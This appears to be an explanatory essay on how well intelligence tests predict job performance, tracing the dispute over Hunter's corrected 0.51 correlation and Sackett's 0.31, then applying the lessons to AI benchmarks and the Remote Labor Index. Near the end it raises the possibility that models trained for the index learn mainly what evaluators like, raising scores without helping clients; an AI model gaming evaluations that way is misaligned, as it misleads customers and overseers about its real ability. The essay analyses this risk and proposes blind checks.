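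Researchers may find it easier to test whether one ability lies behind the scores in models than in people. They can switch off a small part of a model's network and repeat the tests. If this lowered the model's scores on law, coding and arithmetic together but left its grammar and factual recall intact, they would have evidence of a shared ability that didn't depend on correlations between test scores. Akbay asks for this kind of independent access. Neurologists studying people have to wait for injuries, which seldom damage only the part they want to study.

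## Predicting job performance without a theory of intelligence

A customer who doesn't care whether a model is intelligent may still want to know whether its scores predict good work. Employers have long taken the same practical view of intelligence tests. Psychologists never agreed on what g is, but test scores predict performance both at school and at work. How strongly they predict job performance is now disputed.

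For more than twenty years, the standard estimate of the correlation between intelligence test scores and job performance was 0.51. It comes from *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998), which compared 19 ways of choosing employees, from work samples (0.54) to handwriting analysis (0.02). Schmidt and Hunter gave intelligence tests a special place because the tests are cheap, suit applicants without experience and predict how well people learn a job.

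### How 0.27 became 0.51

Until the late 1970s, most personnel psychologists believed that a test could predict performance in a job at one workplace but not in the same job at another, because studies of the same test kept giving different results. Schmidt and Hunter traced most of the disagreement to small samples. If the true correlation between test scores and job performance is 0.25 and each study has 50 employees, chance will spread most of the results between 0 and 0.5. Averaging many studies in a meta-analysis removes much of this noise.

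The figure of 0.51 comes from Hunter's meta-analysis of 515 studies of the US Employment Service's General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB). It applies to jobs of medium complexity, which make up 62% of American jobs. The figures for other jobs ranged from 0.23 for unskilled work to 0.58 for professional and managerial work.

Nobody observed a correlation of 0.51, though. The National Academies' *GATB Validities*, a chapter from a 1989 review, gives the observed average for these medium-complexity jobs as 0.27. Hunter corrected it twice:

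1. Most studies used supervisors' ratings to measure performance, and two supervisors often disagree about the same worker. Hunter assumed a reliability of 0.60. Dividing 0.27 by √0.60 gives 0.35. (He didn't correct for errors in the test, because an employer has to hire with the test as it is.)
2. People who already hold a job vary less in ability than the people who apply for it. According to Salgado and Moscoso (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*, Hunter put the ratio of the two standard deviations at 0.67 on average. Running the range-restriction formula backwards with that ratio turns 0.35 into 0.49, close to Hunter's 0.51.

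The second correction, for range restriction, is more doubtful. Hunter had no scores from applicants, so he pooled the scores of workers from all the jobs and treated their spread as the spread among applicants for each job. The committee behind the 1989 review objected that highly educated people rarely apply for minimum-wage work. It made no correction for range restriction and assumed a reliability of 0.80 for the ratings.

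### The cut to 0.31

The profession mostly kept using 0.51 until Paul Sackett and three colleagues published a reanalysis in 2022. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues explain the argument more plainly in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023). In about 80% of the studies behind such meta-analyses, researchers tested current employees, whom the employer had hired by some other method. Hiring by another method narrows the range of test scores much less than hiring by the test itself.

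Suppose an employer hires the top fifth of applicants by test score. The standard deviation of test scores among those hired is then 0.47 times that among all applicants. If the employer instead hires the top fifth by an interview that correlates at 0.5 with the test, the ratio is 0.90. The interview and the test would have to correlate at 0.84 for the ratio to fall to Hunter's 0.67, and different hiring methods seldom correlate above 0.5.

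Sackett and colleagues therefore left out the correction wherever they had no sound basis for it. *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, an article from SIOP, the field's professional society, sums up the rule as "when in doubt, don't correct". The estimate for intelligence tests fell to 0.31. Structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same planned questions, now had the highest estimate, 0.42.

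Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, challenged the decision not to correct studies of current employees for range restriction. Sackett's team replied in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* that it favours correction whenever the necessary information exists. Other critics pointed out that studies of applicants and of current employees find similar correlations, which suggests similar range restriction. In *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues cite a 1984 review that also separated applicant studies by whether the employer used the test in hiring. As their argument predicts, the average correlation was 0.34 among current employees, 0.30 among applicants hired without the test, and 0.26 among applicants hired using it.

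The most useful new evidence comes from Salgado and Moscoso, who collected 467 of the old reports and recalculated the ratio. Sackett and colleagues take Salgado and Moscoso's figure as 0.77, then raise it to 0.86 because applicants for one job vary about 10% less than the whole workforce. The next table applies each set of assumptions to medium-complexity jobs. The newer studies are 264 from the 1970s and 1980s that Hunter didn't have.

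| Assumptions | Older studies (observed 0.27) | Newer studies (observed 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability 0.60, ratio 0.67 (Hunter) | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Reliability 0.60, ratio 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Reliability 0.60, no correction for range | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Reliability 0.80, no correction for range (1989 committee) | 0.30 | 0.23 |

Hunter's ratio now looks much too extreme. But omitting the correction gives too low a figure whenever there was any range restriction. The best estimate seems to be near 0.4 for the older studies of these jobs and about 0.3 for the newer ones, because the newer data show very little restriction.

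Recent studies give even lower figures. Sackett and colleagues report a meta-analysis of 113 studies from this century, by a team that includes Sackett, which found an average observed correlation of 0.16, or 0.23 after correction. Critics suspected that many of these studies were designed to make a newer test look good by comparison. The team compared studies with and without that aim and found no difference, but called the check preliminary.

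The disagreement has since moved to what employers should do. *A critical review of the use of cognitive ability testing for selection* (Woods and Patterson, 2024) recommends that employers immediately give the tests less weight in graduate hiring and eventually replace them. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025), which several of Sackett's critics co-wrote, argues for keeping the tests.

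### What the numbers mean for an employer

Suppose 500 people apply for 100 jobs, and the employer hires the 100 with the highest test scores. Their scores average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean for all applicants, so their job performance should average 1.40 × r standard deviations above the applicants' mean performance, where r is the correlation between scores and performance. The table assumes that the distributions are bell curves and that everyone accepts the offer. The last row uses Schmidt and Hunter's estimate that the standard deviation of output in skilled jobs is 32% of average output.

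| | Hiring at random | r = 0.23 | r = 0.31 | r = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average performance of those hired (standard deviations) | 0 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Number who perform better than the average applicant | 50 | 63 | 67 | 79 |
| Number who belong to the best fifth of performers | 20 | 30 | 34 | 44 |
| Extra output per person | 0% | 10% | 14% | 23% |

With a correlation of 0.31, a third of the people hired would still perform below the average applicant. But an extra 14% of output is worth the price of a short test.

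Few employers hire at random, however, and an employer that already interviews applicants carefully gains less from adding a test. Sackett and colleagues combined six hiring methods and then removed the intelligence test. On the old figures, the validity of the combination fell from 0.66 to 0.46. On the new ones it fell only from 0.61 to 0.56, which lowers the average performance of the people hired in this example by 0.07 standard deviations. Of the methods they compared, intelligence tests also show the largest average gap between Black and white examinees, so an employer that has to defend its methods under *Griggs* may decide that a gain of 0.07 doesn't justify using the test.

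The validity of intelligence tests also varies a lot around these averages. Sackett and colleagues estimate that it lies between about 0.13 and 0.49 in 80% of settings. Schmidt and Hunter had thought that the real variation was small and might be zero.

### Why prediction can work without understanding

A prediction needs only a link between score and outcome that lasts. Biographical questionnaires show this best. They ask applicants about their past, and there are two ways to score them. A psychologist can decide which answers ought to matter, or an employer can give points to whatever answers its good workers happened to give. The first method has a validity of 0.22 and the second 0.38, although the second requires no idea of why the answers matter. (It does require a large sample of existing workers, or the employer will reward coincidences.)

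One explanation for why intelligence tests predict job performance is that people with high scores pick up job knowledge faster, and that knowledge helps them do the work. This is plausible whether g is one ability, as Spearman thought, or the sum of many small ones, as Thomson thought. But it gives little indication of when the link between scores and performance will weaken, which can happen in several ways.

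A test that predicts performance in one group of workers may not predict it as well in another. The 1989 committee found 72 GATB studies with at least 50 Black and 50 non-minority workers. On average, the scores predicted performance less well for the Black workers. An employer that knew only the overall correlation would not have known this.

**The job changes.** Between the older and newer GATB studies, the average observed correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.21 for the verbal and numerical tests, and from 0.25 to 0.13 for coordination and dexterity. The committee checked whether the newer studies covered different jobs, measured performance differently, had more range restriction or mixed several employers. It found that none of these explained the drop, which it called a mystery. Sackett and colleagues suggest that this century's figures are low because manufacturing has shrunk and because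 supervisors now also rate teamwork. The second explanation is more convincing, because Hunter found higher validities in complex jobs, so losing simple factory jobs could just as well have raised the average.

**The outcome measure shares the test's faults.** Suppose half of a firm's workers belong to a group that scores one standard deviation lower on the test, and supervisors underrate that group by half a standard deviation. Even if scores don't predict ratings within either group, the two will correlate at 0.11 across all workers, and the firm will mistake the supervisors' prejudice for evidence that its test predicts performance.

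A shared format can have a similar effect. Across all the GATB studies of medium-complexity jobs, the verbal and numerical tests correlated at 0.35 with success in training and 0.23 with performance at work. The committee noted that training courses usually end in a written exam, which resembles the test. Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, report that validities in another set of studies were 0.49 against hands-on tests of job tasks and 0.27 against supervisors' ratings. They think the ratings may measure performance poorly. That could be right, but a hands-on test also resembles an intelligence test in that people know they are being watched and try their hardest.

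### Coaching people and training models

Examinees can also weaken a test's predictions by preparing for it, though people's gains are usually modest. Donald Powers and Donald Rock estimated in 1999 that commercial courses added about 8 points to verbal SAT scores and 18 to mathematics scores, on a scale with a standard deviation of roughly 110.

If everybody gains equally from coaching, the ranking stays the same and so does the validity. Coaching lowers the validity when only some people get it. Suppose half the applicants gain g standard deviations in a way that doesn't help them at work. The validity is then divided by √(1 + g²/4). A gain of 18 SAT points is 0.16 standard deviations, which leaves a validity of 0.31 practically unchanged. A gain of 3 standard deviations would cut it to 0.17.

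A few weeks of evening classes probably wouldn't produce gains that large, but an AI developer can train a model on millions of similar problems. If some developers do this for a benchmark and others don't, the scores may mostly reflect which models were trained this way.

Practice does much less harm when the test is a sample of the job. Sackett and colleagues say one advantage of work samples and job-knowledge tests is that an employer can tell candidates what to practise. A welder who practises for a welding test becomes a better welder. Similarly, training a model on real software bugs should make it better at fixing bugs, whereas training it on coloured grids may teach it little that a customer needs.

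### Do benchmark scores predict paid work?

Some benchmarks now imitate jobs. *One Capability or Many*, from August 2026, tested whether four of these "economic" benchmarks measure anything that a general average misses. The four were GDPval, which uses tasks from paid professions; Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line; and two tests of agents that use tools in conversation with customers. The study used 96 model configurations with scores on all four and on eight other benchmarks. Its hypotheses and pass marks were set before the analysis.

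In the structural test, the four economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own once the trend with release date was removed. Parallel analysis, the strict rule for counting factors, supported only one factor, since the second reached 0.91, below the threshold of 1.57. When three factors were extracted anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one, but no rule supported extracting three.

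In the predictive test described earlier, three factors predicted a hidden economic benchmark slightly better than a simple average did, at least with the best-fitting methods. The gain was clear for three of the four benchmarks but could have been chance for the fourth. On this test, the average leaves out some information that helps predict performance on the economic benchmarks.

The two verdicts are compatible because the structural rule requires a new factor to account for a lot of shared variation, while the predictive test requires only a small but steady gain. The eight other benchmarks improved slightly more than the economic ones, so the gain wasn't specific to paid work.

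The study predicted one benchmark from others on the same leaderboard, including the three remaining economic ones, which is like predicting a student's chemistry mark from the other exams. It included no outcome from outside the leaderboard, so neither test measures predictive validity as an employer would understand it.

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to one. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced it, the best agent scored 2.5%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

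It is easy to find a benchmark that fits these three results and another that doesn't. Fable 5.2 also beats Astra on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, but Astra beats Opus 5.5 on TheoPhysEval's physics problems and ties with it on freelance work. Three models are far too few to estimate a correlation. Even with 20 models, an observed correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 0.92.

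Adding the 2025 models would bring back the problem of release date, since nearly every benchmark score rose along with the jump from 2.5% to 41.3%. In *One Capability or Many*, release date and model size alone predicted 46% of the variation in the economic benchmarks. To be worth running, a benchmark has to predict performance better than release date and size do, ideally among models released within a few months of each other. The early results can't help much with this comparison, because the best agent failed 97.5% of the projects and the differences between agents were too small to predict.

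In hiring, most of the top predictors Sackett and colleagues found were specific to the job, which suggests that benchmarks built from particular kinds of work should predict best. An early sign of this for AI comes from a 2026 study by Wan and colleagues, described in *One Capability or Many*. Its benchmarks for single occupations predicted GDPval scores at least as well as general benchmarks did in most comparisons, but the study covered only ten models, and GDPval is itself a benchmark.

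The Remote Labor Index may also become harder to use as an outcome. Anthropic put its score on the index in a launch announcement, which gives other developers a reason to train for it. The index would remain a fair measure if that training made models better at freelance work in general, but models could instead learn mainly what the evaluators like, which would raise their scores without helping clients. Evaluators could check which had happened by commissioning new projects and having the clients judge the work without knowing who did it.

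Even a good correlation would show a business only which model is likely to do better, not how often that model will succeed. Fable 5.2 succeeded about twice as often as its nearest rivals here, but it still fell short of the professional standard on 58.7% of the projects. A company that gives it such work needs to know how much it costs to find and fix its failures.
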